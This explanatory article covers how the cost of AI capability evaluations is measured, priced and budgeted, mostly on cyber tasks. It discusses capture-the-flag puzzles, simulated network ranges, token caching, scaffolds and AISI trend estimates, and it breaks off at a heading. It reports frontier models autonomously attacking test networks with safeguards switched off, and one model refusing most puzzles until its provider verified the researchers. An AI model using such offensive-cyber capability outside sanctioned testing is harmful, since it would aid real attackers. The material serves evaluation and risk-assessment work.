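# Measuring and reporting what AI models cost to run in capability evaluations, especially on cyber tasks

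## What a cyber evaluation is and why its cost is measured

A cyber evaluation tests how well an AI model can carry out a computer-security task, such as breaking into a network built for the test. AI developers, government institutes and specialist companies run these tests, mainly to judge how much a model could help an attacker. The score is usually the share of attempts that succeeded. In 2025 and 2026 some evaluators began to report cost alongside the score, because running a model on a task for hours costs money, and the amount affects who else could get the same result.

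### The parts of a test

The model being evaluated is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and companies that sell access to models charge by the token. A language model can't access a network on its own, so evaluators connect it to software called a scaffold. The scaffold passes the task to the model, gives it tools, manages its memory and determines when to stop. When the task requires an action, such as opening a file or starting a program, the model writes a request called a tool call. The scaffold carries out the request and returns the output.

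A run is one attempt by a model at one task, from the first prompt until the model succeeds, gives up or hits a limit. Models produce different text each time, so evaluators repeat the same task and report a success rate, which is the number of successful runs divided by the number of all runs. The limit, called the run's budget, can be a cap on tokens, dollars, time or turns. A turn is one reply from the model and the tool call that goes with it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, explained in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) that caps keep tests affordable and comparable.

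### Puzzles, simulated networks and real software

The first cyber tests of language models were multiple-choice questions, according to *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* by Irregular, a company that builds and runs such tests. Evaluators then borrowed puzzles from hacking competitions, and later built longer, more realistic exercises. Most of the cost figures of 2025 and 2026 come from three kinds of test.

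A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained security puzzle. The testers hide a string of characters, the flag, somewhere in the target system, and the model succeeds if it recovers the string, which is trivial to check. AISI has 96 of these narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, from those a technically minded novice could solve to expert tasks that call for ten or more years of experience. In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved the expert tasks 73% of the time. No model had solved any of them before April 2025.

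A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attack takes many linked steps. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Strictly, a run succeeds only if the model finishes the range, but testers also count completed steps, and the two measures can give quite different impressions. Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The range is easier to attack than most real companies because it has no defenders watching and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms.

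AISI has since built harder ranges. One of them, Zero Energy, is a company network with stronger security controls. The designers didn't plant a way in, so a model has to find its own attack path. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that those two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none. All three models had their cyber safeguards switched off.

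In the remaining kind of test, the model looks for unknown flaws in real software instead of working in a simulation. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite uses real programs and devices, and a run succeeds when the model achieves a concrete security objective against one of them. Nobody planted the flaws, so there is no answer key, and someone has to confirm that any flaw the model reports is real. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium, 39% of the hard and none in the top "elite" tier. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy, 15% of the medium and 17% of the hard. Neither model did worse on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels may not be a good guide to what is difficult for a model.

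### One run, from the first prompt to the end

In a capture-the-flag task, for example, the scaffold first sends the model a prompt with the task, the rules and a list of tools. The model replies with some reasoning and a tool call. The scaffold executes the call, adds the output to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model reads all of it and writes another reply, and the cycle repeats.

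That re-reading accounts for most of the tokens. If the first prompt is *p* tokens long and each round adds *a* tokens, the model reads *np* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens over *n* rounds. For example, suppose the first prompt is 2,000 tokens long and each round adds 1,000 more, of which the model writes 300 and the tools return 700. Over 100 rounds, the model reads 5.15 million tokens and writes 30,000. Doubling the rounds to 200 nearly quadruples the tokens read, to 20.3 million.

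Measurements on programming tasks show the same lopsidedness. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models fix 500 real software bugs, four runs per bug, and logged every round. The models used about 3,500 times as many tokens as they would on a single reasoning question about code and 1,200 times as many as in a chat about code. Tokens read, not tokens written, made up most of the cost, even with the discount that providers give for text a model has recently processed. (The paper calls the growth "exponential". If each round adds about the same amount, it is quadratic, which is bad enough.)

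A model can only read a limited amount of text at once, so no scaffold can let a conversation grow forever. For its long runs, AISI adds a compaction tool that lets the model keep track of more history within that limit. Some runs on The Last Ones have used up to 100 million tokens.

A run stops when it finds the flag, but one that doesn't find it can continue until the budget is gone, which makes failures expensive. Bai and colleagues found that models generally used more tokens on the 100 bugs that every model failed to fix than on the 230 that every model fixed. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. The more expensive runs repeatedly opened and edited the same files. These were coding tasks, and the exact figures may not apply to cyber work, but Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* describes the same pattern in the company's own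 security challenges, where failed attempts run to the limit and raise the average.

### Reasons to measure cost

The simplest reason to measure cost is to see who could afford a capability. Irregular gives the example of a task that a model solves in 1% of runs, at $1 per run. Despite the low success rate, an attacker who keeps trying can expect to spend about $100 before it works (the expected cost per success), which many criminals could afford. This reasoning assumes that the attacker can fail repeatedly without consequences. Irregular acknowledges that it doesn't apply to cases such as a state group attacking one well-guarded system, where a single failed attempt might alert the defenders and close the way in.

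Measuring cost also makes comparisons between models fairer, whether fairness means giving each model the same number of tokens or the same amount of money. AISI caps its narrow tasks at 2.5 million tokens partly so that it can compare models, and accepts that the cap lowers their scores. But the same number of tokens costs much more on some models than on others. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts the price of a 100-million-token range run at roughly $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. GLM-5.2 got as far into The Last Ones as Opus 4.5 did, for about half the money. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about a seventieth as much as the Opus models but got less far. For most purposes, ranking these models correctly requires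 knowing both how many steps they completed and how much they cost to run.

The amount spent on a run matters most when the run fails, because the failure may only mean that the testers stopped too early. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested completed The Last Ones on less than 30 million tokens. If the testers had stopped every run at 2.5 million, Mythos Preview would have scored zero, the same as a model with no hope of finishing. Irregular similarly argues that you learn something about a model when a task remains unsolved after $10,000 of tokens, but very little when the testers abandon it after $2.

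### Where the practice came from

The case for reporting cost came from research on AI agents in general. An agent is a model together with its scaffold. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues at Princeton (2024) argued in *AI Agents That Matter* that reporting accuracy without cost is misleading, because anyone can raise accuracy by calling the model again. When a program can check the answers, there is no obvious limit to how far repeated calls can raise accuracy. They cited AlphaCode, a code-writing system whose accuracy rose from near zero to over 15% with a thousand retries and over 30% with a million.

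Their own experiment used HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with example tests. They compared three elaborate published agents, which debug their code, explore alternatives or "reflect" on mistakes, with some crude substitutes. One tried again, up to five times, if the code failed the example tests. Another did the same but raised the randomness of the model's output with each try. A third started with a cheap model and switched to more expensive ones after a failure. The version with rising randomness did about as well as the best elaborate agent. Two of the elaborate agents, Reflexion and LDB, cost over 50% more than it did, and LATS cost over 50 times more. None of the papers on these agents had reported cost as a main result.

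HumanEval is easy, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that the elaborate designs might help on harder problems, so the experiment's findings about agent design may not extend to them. Even so, if retrying can raise a score, the score should be reported with its cost.

Retries matter more in security evaluations than in rankings of agent designs. Kapoor and colleagues called retrying a scientifically meaningless way to improve accuracy, which is true when the goal is to compare designs. But an attacker who finds the flag on the hundredth try has still succeeded, so the only question is what a hundred tries cost.

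The blog post *New paper*, published by the same team within two months of the original finding, reported that plots of accuracy against cost were becoming more common. The larger follow-up was a public ranking, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). It ran 9 models on 9 sets of tasks, 21,730 runs in all, for about $40,000, and recorded the tokens and dollar cost of each run. The most expensive entry was among the best available for its price on only one of the nine sets. Raising the models' "reasoning effort", a setting that lets them write more before they answer, did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

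The paper's most quoted result comes from a set of web-browsing tasks on which one agent cost $1,577 and another cost $171. The cheaper agent scored about two percentage points higher. The paper presents this as a case of scaffolds driving cost, but the two agents also used different models (Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5), so it is hard to say how much of the ninefold difference in cost is due to the scaffold. The conclusion in Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) is probably safer: such a score measures a model, a scaffold and a token budget together, and a ranking that leaves out cost favors whoever spends most.

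The site for Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* has grown to 26,597 runs, though the team has paused adding new models while it works on measuring reliability. The 2025 version did not cover cybersecurity, where reporting was slower to change. When Irregular argued for a cost metric after the release of GPT-5.2, it could name only two notable exceptions to the usual practice of publishing success rates alone. Both were in system cards, the reports that developers issue with new models.

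### What a cost figure can refer to

People now quote several different things as "the cost" of an AI attack. One is the cost of the whole task, which covers everything spent to get from the starting information to a verified result, including failed runs. This is easily confused with the price of a single run. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, so AISI's $85 was the price of an attempt, not a completed break-in.

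Another is a cost that covers only part of the task. A cheap model might recognise a flaw for a few cents when given the right piece of code, but that cost doesn't include finding the code. This omission matters in the dispute over whether small models can match Mythos Preview.

Some cost figures give only a price per token. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and $0.40. The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses on it. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same bugs. A model with half the price per token that uses three times as many tokens costs 50% more to run.

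## Recording what a run uses and putting a price on it

Providers charge different prices for different kinds of tokens, so working out what a run cost takes a separate count of each kind. The formula is:

cost = (new input × its price) + (cached input × its price) + (cache writes × their price) + (output × its price) + paid tools

New input is text the provider is processing for the first time, such as the task description or the latest tool result. Cached input is text from earlier in the conversation. The provider has stored the results of processing it and charges less to reuse them, often a tenth of the normal input price. Some providers also charge for a cache write, which stores these results. Output is everything the model writes, including the reasoning before a reply, which the user may never see. Paid tools are outside services that charge per use, such as a search engine.

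### A worked example

The discount for cached input matters because most of an agent's input repeats text from earlier turns. In a hypothetical run of 40 turns, the first prompt is 5,000 tokens long and each turn adds 2,000 tokens, of which the model writes 500 and the tools return 1,500. Input costs $5 per million tokens and output costs $30 per million.

The model reads 5,000 tokens on the first turn, 7,000 on the second and 83,000 on the fortieth. The average over all 40 turns is 44,000, for a total of 1.76 million input tokens.

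Only 83,000 of the 1.76 million tokens are new. These are the first prompt and the 2,000 tokens added in each of the 39 later turns. The model's replies count as output when it writes them and as input when it next reads them. The rest are repeats of earlier input, and the cost of the run depends mostly on what the provider charges for them.

| | Tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with re-read text at a tenth of the price |
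|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 83,000 | $0.415 | $0.415 |
| Re-read input | 1,677,000 | $8.385 | $0.839 |
| Output | 20,000 | $0.600 | $0.600 |
| Total | 1,780,000 | $9.40 | $1.85 |

The table does not account for cache writes. If the provider charged 25% more than the normal input price to store the new text, the run would cost about ten cents more.

The same 1.78 million tokens can therefore cost $9.40 without caching or $1.85 with it, so a total token count isn't enough to work out a cost. The amount of re-reading still grows with caching. Doubling this run to 80 turns would raise the cost to $34.80 without caching and $5.29 with it, so even the cached cost nearly triples.

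The discount only applies while the beginning of the prompt stays exactly the same. If the scaffold deletes or rewrites something early in the conversation, the provider reprocesses everything after that point at full price. Providers also delete the stored text after a while, so a slow tool can raise the cost of a run by delaying the next request.

### Counting the tokens

*MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on finding flaws in 13 Android apps, reports its costs in unusual detail. It covers five combinations of model and scaffold, each run 100 times. The 500 runs cost $6,973.19 in total, with a median of $10.95 and a mean of about $13.95 per run. The researchers used the provider's dollar total where the log contained one, and otherwise calculated the cost from the token counts and a price sheet.

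That calculation is easy to get wrong. The MobileCybench paper warns that its token columns mean different things for different providers. Its "input" count is 1,205.6 million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.5 million for Claude Opus 4.8. But GPT-5.5's count appears to include 1,151.9 million cached tokens, whereas Opus 4.8's 1,368.8 million cached tokens are in a separate column. Charging all of GPT-5.5's input at its list price of $5 per million tokens would give a bill of over $6,000, while the reported cost is $1,861.

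The figure of 0.5 million tokens for Opus 4.8 has a different problem. It comes to about 5,000 tokens per run, but the runs averaged 136 turns, so the model must have read far more new text than that. Most of that text was probably billed as cache writes, which the released accounts don't count. The omission shouldn't affect the dollar total much, because for most of the Opus 4.8 runs the researchers used cost reports logged by the scaffold, Anthropic's Claude Code. But nobody can recalculate the total from the published token counts.

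Reasoning tokens need the same care, because adding them to output tokens counts them twice if the provider already includes them in output. The accounts list 4.2 million output tokens and 2.0 million reasoning tokens for GPT-5.5, but 19.9 million output tokens and no reasoning tokens for Opus 4.8.

One MobileCybench run ended before Claude Code reported its cost, so the researchers calculated the cost from its token counts. A simpler accounting system might have recorded the cost as zero. Runs that hit a limit tend to be long and expensive, so losing their costs would make a model look cheaper than it is. Saving the token counts after every call avoids this problem.

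### Deciding what to count

The token bill leaves out many of the costs of a run, and evaluators differ on which of them to count. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) includes a price list that shows which costs it counts. The paper tests models on Cybench, a set of 39 capture-the-flag puzzles, and on BOTS v1, in which a model investigates two recorded attacks on a fictional company by searching its logs and then answers 31 questions.

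For the investigations, the models could also buy information, and a total based only on tokens would leave out these purchases. A web search cost half a cent, a preview of a domain name's ownership history cost 2.58 cents, and the full history cost $1.29. Claude Opus 4.8 spent an average of $0.31 on each attempt at a question, including lookups, so one full history would cost about four times as much as its average attempt.

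Kassianik and colleagues saved the results of ownership lookups so that they wouldn't have to buy the same record twice, but they charged the models full price every time. I.e., the reported cost is somewhat higher than what the researchers paid. This seems right to me only in the sense that matters here: 

someone who ran the agent once would have no saved results and would pay for every lookup. The discount for cached tokens is different, because every customer gets it.

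Kassianik and colleagues count the command line, Python and the log searches as free, and leave out servers, storage and the time analysts spend reviewing answers. Zhang and colleagues similarly leave out the computers that ran the simulated phones and all human work. The computers would probably add little to the cost. The 500 runs took 373.5 hours, so renting machines at an assumed 50 cents an hour would add about $190, or less than 3%.

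At an assumed $100 an hour, 70 hours of a specialist's time would cost as much as all 500 runs. MobileCybench required people to write and review 495 automatic checks to detect successful attacks, sort through possible flaws, and report the real ones to the apps' developers. This work almost certainly took much longer than 70 hours. The checks are a one-time expense that later tests can share, but reviewing new findings costs money every time.

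Some evaluations also pay for models to grade runs. StealthBench, by Dawson and Wood (2026), tests whether agents can complete security tasks discreetly. Checking whether an agent found the hidden string is free, but to judge its discretion, three models read the record of each run and vote. Their 2,310 verdicts cost $62.30, out of a total of $345.42. Dawson and Wood describe this as an overhead of about 18%, which is the judges' share of the total. The judges added 22% to the $283.12 spent on the agents, which is the percentage to use when adding judges to a budget that covers only agents.

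Whether to include the cost of graders depends on what the figure is for. A laboratory planning an evaluation has to pay for them, but an attacker using the same model does not. If the figure is meant to show what a capability costs, it should leave graders out, except where the agent relies on the grader's answer to succeed. For example, a second model that filters out false alarms before the agent reports a flaw is part of the method, so its cost should be included.

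Failed calls are harder to handle consistently. Six of 117 attempts by the model MiniMax M3 broke down because of connection errors and similar faults. Kassianik and colleagues counted them as failures because their evaluation tested the model and its provider together. Their reported cost for GPT-5.5 also includes the logs of three attempts that hit a usage quota. Dawson and Wood instead discarded runs with infrastructure errors and repeated them. They planned 560 runs and ended up with 771 usable ones. Their total cost covers only those 771 and leaves out any money spent on the discarded runs.

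Both approaches are defensible, but the discarded spending should appear somewhere, because someone repeating the evaluation will probably run into similar errors and pay for them.

Refusals cause the opposite problem by making a model look cheap. GPT-5.6 Sol's 117 first attempts at the Cybench puzzles cost $1.55 in total, compared with $94.58 for Claude Opus 4.8, but Sol refused 106 of the 117. Its success rate rose from 9.4% to 87.2% in a later set of runs, after OpenAI verified the researchers' account, though other things may also have changed between the two dates. The $1.55 is what the researchers spent, but it is almost useless for estimating what it costs to solve a puzzle with Sol.

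### How much the scaffold changes the bill

The web-browsing comparison in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard couldn't separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu and Chen, 2026) comes closer because it compares three scaffolds running the same model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, on the same ten tasks. In each task, the agent gets the code of a real program and has up to two hours to find an input that crashes the program.

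| Scaffold | Tasks solved | Total cost | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 10 of 10 | $8.58 | 1.9 hours |
| EnIGMA | 5 of 10 | $21.06 | 10.8 hours |
| Cybench | 5 of 10 | $49.34 | 13.5 hours |

Cybench here is a scaffold that shares its name with the set of puzzles. The most expensive scaffold cost nearly six times as much as the cheapest but solved half as many tasks.

Each scaffold attempted each task only once, so some of this could be luck. But Lu and Chen also repeated the experiment with four add-ons meant to save money. Across all the runs, OpenCode succeeded in all 50 attempts and never cost more than $11.26 for a set of ten tasks. Cybench succeeded in 21 of 50 and EnIGMA in 19. It would be very surprising if luck explained that difference. The exact ratio is less reliable, since Cybench's cost ranged from $15.25 to $49.34 depending on the add-on.

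Lu and Chen suggest that how a scaffold handles long conversations may be part of the reason. EnIGMA and Cybench cut off old text, which can force the model to repeat work. It can also invalidate the cache, because it changes the beginning of the prompt. In the invented run above, losing the cache altogether would raise the cost from $1.85 to as much as $9.40. However, the experiment didn't test this explanation separately. Another possible explanation is that failing agents keep spending until they give up or run out of time. In 17 of the 50 runs with each of these two scaffolds, there is no sign that the agent ever got a result from testing an input, and all of those runs failed. OpenCode had no such runs.

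The add-ons are also a good reason to count every model a scaffold uses. One of them, Revelio, has a model list possible flaws before the main agent starts. With OpenAI's Codex scaffold and GPT-5.5, it cut the main model's bill by about 39%, but the preliminary work cost enough to raise the total from $21.43 to $24.75. All four add-ons made OpenCode 18% to 31% more expensive, and it was already solving every task without them.

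A cost figure should name the scaffold and its version as well as the model. The version can change during an evaluation. Zhang and colleagues, for example, did 30 of their 100 Opus 4.8 runs on one version of Claude Code and 70 on a later one. The success rate was 30% on the older version and 20% on the newer, but this doesn't show that the update made the agent worse, because there were so few runs and the mix of tasks may have differed.

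### When a model has no public price

Evaluators often test models before their release, when there is no price to put into the formula. They usually use the price of a similar model instead. That price can be badly wrong, as it was for OpenAI's o3, which the ARC Prize Foundation tested on its visual puzzles in December 2024.

The strongest configuration tried each of 100 puzzles 1,024 times and scored 87.5%. It used 5.7 billion tokens, or 57 million per puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The token count has stayed the same, but the estimated cost per puzzle rose about ninefold and then fell most of the way back.

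| Estimate | Model whose price ARC Prize used | Approximate price per million tokens | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | Not stated | $60 | $3,400 |
| March 2025 | o1-pro | $600 | up to $30,000 |
| December 2025 | o3-pro | $80 | $4,560 |

The first estimate comes from Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle*, and dividing it by the number of tokens gives the $60. In March 2025, OpenAI still hadn't priced o3, and ARC Prize decided that o1-pro, then an exceptionally expensive model, was a better guide. Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3 costs way way more than you think* that this raised the estimate to around $30,000, although nothing about the test had changed. In December 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of o3-pro and the estimate fell again.

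The choice of price could have affected the rankings. ARC Prize's public leaderboard had a $10,000 cost limit, and a weaker o3 configuration qualified with a score of 75.7%. Its 33.5 million tokens cost $2,680 at the o3-pro price, but would have cost about $20,100 at $600 per million tokens, about twice the limit.

One row of ARC Prize's results still seems to use the old price. It lists $66,772 for 111 million tokens, or about $600 per million, while the other rows use $80 per million. At the newer price, the run would cost $8,880. Readers can easily spot the discrepancy only because ARC Prize published the token counts.

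Estimating a run's cost from its token count is also safer than multiplying another run's cost by a ratio of computing power. When the results came out, ARC Prize reported that the weaker configuration cost $6,677 to run on 400 public puzzles and that the stronger one used about 172 times as much computing power. The programmer Simon Willison multiplied the two figures and roughly estimated the stronger configuration's cost at $1.15 million. The results now list 9.5 billion tokens for that configuration's run, which would have cost about $570,000 at the same price per token, or about half of Willison's estimate.

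OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 but confirmed that it wasn't the same model ARC Prize had tested. The tested model never had an official price, so the $4,560 is still an estimate based on a different product's price.

ARC Prize still uses another model's prices when it has to. In a note on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, it labels some costs as provisional, names Gemini 3 Pro as the source of the price and promises to retest the model once it is released. That is a reasonable minimum, but it would be better to also publish the token counts for each billed class and the date of the price sheet, and to give a range when two existing models are about equally good guides. For o3, a range of $3,400 to $34,000 per puzzle would have looked embarrassingly wide, but it would have accurately reflected how little anyone knew.

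Open-weight models have no single price, because any company can host them and set its own. Kassianik and colleagues used one main provider and two backups for each of these models, and priced the runs at the average of the three. This keeps the result from depending on a single company's price, but the average may not match the actual bill, since the main provider presumably handled most of the calls. To work out what a run would cost at the cheapest provider, a reader needs the token counts and that provider's prices, including its discount for cached text.

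## Setting the spending limit for each run

The budget an evaluator sets largely determines what a failed run costs. It also affects the score, because a run that hits the limit counts as a failure even if the model would have succeeded a few turns later.

### Tokens, dollars, turns or time

A token limit is convenient for comparing models over time, because it doesn't change when a provider changes its prices. However, the number of turns doesn't rise in proportion to the limit, because the model re-reads an ever longer conversation. The hypothetical 40-turn run priced above used 1.78 million tokens, and a limit of 2.5 million would stop it on its 48th turn. A limit of 50 million is 20 times as large but would only get the run to its 222nd turn. If the scaffold compacted the conversation by summarizing it in about 10,000 tokens whenever it reached 130,000, the same 50 million tokens would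 last roughly 700 turns.

A dollar limit makes more sense for measuring what someone could afford to do with a model. It gives a cheap model more tokens than an expensive one, as a real customer's budget would. However, the result depends on token prices, which may not have been set for an unreleased model.

Turn limits are easy to enforce, but models differ in how much they do per turn. In the Cybench tests by Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.5 averaged 20.6 tool calls per run and DeepSeek V4-Flash averaged 144.7, yet their full sets of runs cost similar amounts ($42.47 and $48.88). A limit of 50 calls would have barely affected most models, but DeepSeek V4-Flash was still solving new puzzles after more than 800 calls.

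How much a model can do within a time limit depends partly on how busy the provider's servers are and how long the tools take to run. A time limit is mostly useful when time itself matters, e.g. when testing whether an attack could finish overnight.

Evaluators often set several limits at once, and a run stops at the first one it reaches. When Kassianik and colleagues doubled DeepSeek V4-Flash's dollar limit on the log investigations from $2.10 to $4.20, its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9% of the available points. But they also had a limit of 250 messages, which stopped 8 of the 93 runs at the lower dollar limit and 14 of 93 at the higher one, and raising the dollar limit couldn't help those runs.

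### Reading a cost–success curve

A cost–success curve plots the success rate against the budget allowed per run. An evaluator can draw the whole curve from one set of long runs by counting each run as a success only at budgets that cover what it had used when it succeeded. Suppose an evaluator gives ten runs 50 million tokens each, and three of them succeed, after 3, 8 and 40 million tokens. The curve rises to 10% at 3 million tokens, 20% at 8 million and 30% at 40 million.

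A curve drawn this way can only rise or stay flat. If it is still rising when the runs stop, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do, as AISI points out. In the example, some of the seven failed runs might have succeeded with 60 or 100 million tokens.

In a July 2026 note, METR, a research nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, compares several ways to reduce a curve of score against budget to a single number. The usual way is to fix a budget and report the score at that budget. The alternative is to fix a target score and report the smallest budget that reaches it.

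Results from Kassianik and colleagues allow models to be compared at a fixed budget or a fixed success rate. With a budget of $0.80 per run, GPT-5.5 solved 91.5% of the Cybench puzzles, DeepSeek V4-Flash 76.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 55.6%. To solve 80% of the puzzles, GPT-5.5 needed less than $0.80 per run and DeepSeek V4-Flash needed between $0.80 and $2.10. Opus 4.8 didn't reach 80% within the full $2.10, so the results give no cost for it at that target.

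That gap is the main weakness of a fixed target. Newer models reach scores that older ones could hardly have reached at any price, and a cost comparison can't include a model that never reaches the target. METR notes that a fixed target would be enough to describe progress if newer models differed only in needing proportionally less money for every score.

### What larger budgets found in cyber tests

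Until late 2025, small budgets did little harm. Models lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from mistakes, so more tokens mostly made their failures more expensive. AISI and Irregular reported in March 2026 that this had changed. Each had tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private cyber tasks, with budgets of up to 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular.

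Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models also improved with larger budgets, but the newer ones made better use of them. The success rates AISI measured rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled.

Raising the token limit increases the success rate slowly. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per run, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million.

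Individual runs were still fairly cheap. AISI's cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's averaged under $1 on easier challenges and up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. But the total gets expensive. At $10 per run, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost $3,550 for one model and $35,500 for ten.

AISI warns that it had too few runs to estimate the true success rates precisely, and that it couldn't say how much of the improvement came from the scaffold. Even so, a 10-million-token limit would have hidden some successes. The budget at which a success costs least may be well below the largest one tested, but an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can do something at all should test larger budgets too.

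Token limits can also differ within a single evaluation. AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 2.5 million tokens on its two easier levels of capture-the-flag tasks and up to 50 million on the two harder ones. The model scored 73% on expert tasks, where the 50-million-token limit applied.

### Seven benchmarks with the same method

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether larger budgets help on other kinds of tasks. The main experiment ran six models, three generations each of Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5 series, on five benchmarks outside security. Every model used the same scaffold, with compaction, and attempted each task five times under each of two feedback conditions.

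In one condition, the scaffold acknowledged each answer without revealing whether it was correct. In the other, it told the model whether each answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct one. For HealthBench, which gives partial credit, the scaffold reported a score instead. Models could submit up to 999 answers per run, but a separate model stopped the run if it detected at least three equivalent answers in a row.

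The researchers added existing AISI data from two cyber tests, covering ten models on capture-the-flag tasks and five on The Last Ones. In both tests, the models always received feedback on whether they had succeeded.

| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Limit tested (tokens) | Average gain beyond usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
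| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench (Hard) | Medicine | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |
| AISI capture-the-flag | Security | 71 | not compared | 50 million | not compared |
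| The Last Ones | Security | 1 | not compared | 100 million | not compared |

The "usual" token budgets for the two software benchmarks are estimates. Published tests allow up to 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro and up to 3.3 hours on TerminalBench, and McFadyen and colleagues worked out how many tokens their own runs had used by those points.

The paper's abstract lists TerminalBench among the benchmarks that improve substantially with larger budgets, which is hard to reconcile with a gain of 1.3 points. The difference probably comes from the starting budget. AISI reports an improvement of about 25% on the two software benchmarks from 1 million to 10 million tokens, so most of the gain came at budgets that some evaluators already allow. The FrontierMath result also needs caution, because the gain varied widely between models and, with only 12 tasks, 11.7 points is less than a task and a half.

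Security tasks had some of the clearest room for improvement. On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam. Letting models submit further answers raised the success rate by 25.2 points when they learned whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they didn't. Feedback is realistic for many security tasks, because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked, but less realistic for a difficult exam question. The condition without feedback was also generous, since a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one.

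Newer models generally benefited more from large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues split the improvement into reach (how many tasks a model solves in at least two runs), reliability (how often it solves those tasks) and efficiency (how many output tokens it needs). Most of the improvement across the benchmarks came from reach and reliability, but efficiency also improved significantly on the capture-the-flag tasks. The efficiency measure doesn't show how much cheaper the newer models were to run, because it leaves out re-read input, which makes up most of an agent's bill.

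### How the budget changes a trend

If newer models gain more from a large budget, a small budget will make progress look slower than it is. The effect is easiest to see in time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is how long a human expert would take on tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task.

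According to later AISI estimates, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's time horizon from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. The frontier time horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

AISI previously estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at 2.5 million tokens. With a trend 60% steeper, it would double about every 2.9 months, although AISI's two calculations cover different periods. The choice of budget seems to matter more than the choice of models, since leaving any single model out of the earlier calculation only moved the estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

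The likely reason is that longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens and compared its token count with the time a human would need. Token counts grew in proportion to human time raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If a one-hour task took 2 million tokens, an eight-hour task would take about 9 to 16 million. A limit of 2.5 million would let a model finish the one-hour task but not the eight-hour one, however capable it was.

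The cap mostly removes the long tasks, which newer models have only recently become able to solve, but its effect varies considerably. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks every time within 2.5 million tokens, so a larger budget could only have helped it on shorter ones. The cap did limit GPT-5.5 on the longest tasks. It solved five of the six every time with the cap, but solved the sixth every time only without it.

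The 14-hour figure is also quite uncertain. When AISI described the task suite earlier in 2026, the longest task took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more, so a 14-hour horizon may be longer than any task the models attempted. AISI said that without the 2.5-million-token limit, success rates were so high that it couldn't calculate horizons. The later estimates use a penalized statistical fit, which can give a finite answer when a model solves nearly everything, but that answer depends heavily on the fit.

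This is why AISI keeps the low limit for tracking trends. That seems reasonable as long as readers know that the trend describes progress under a small, fixed limit. It would be a mistake to use the same number to estimate what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

### The Last Ones

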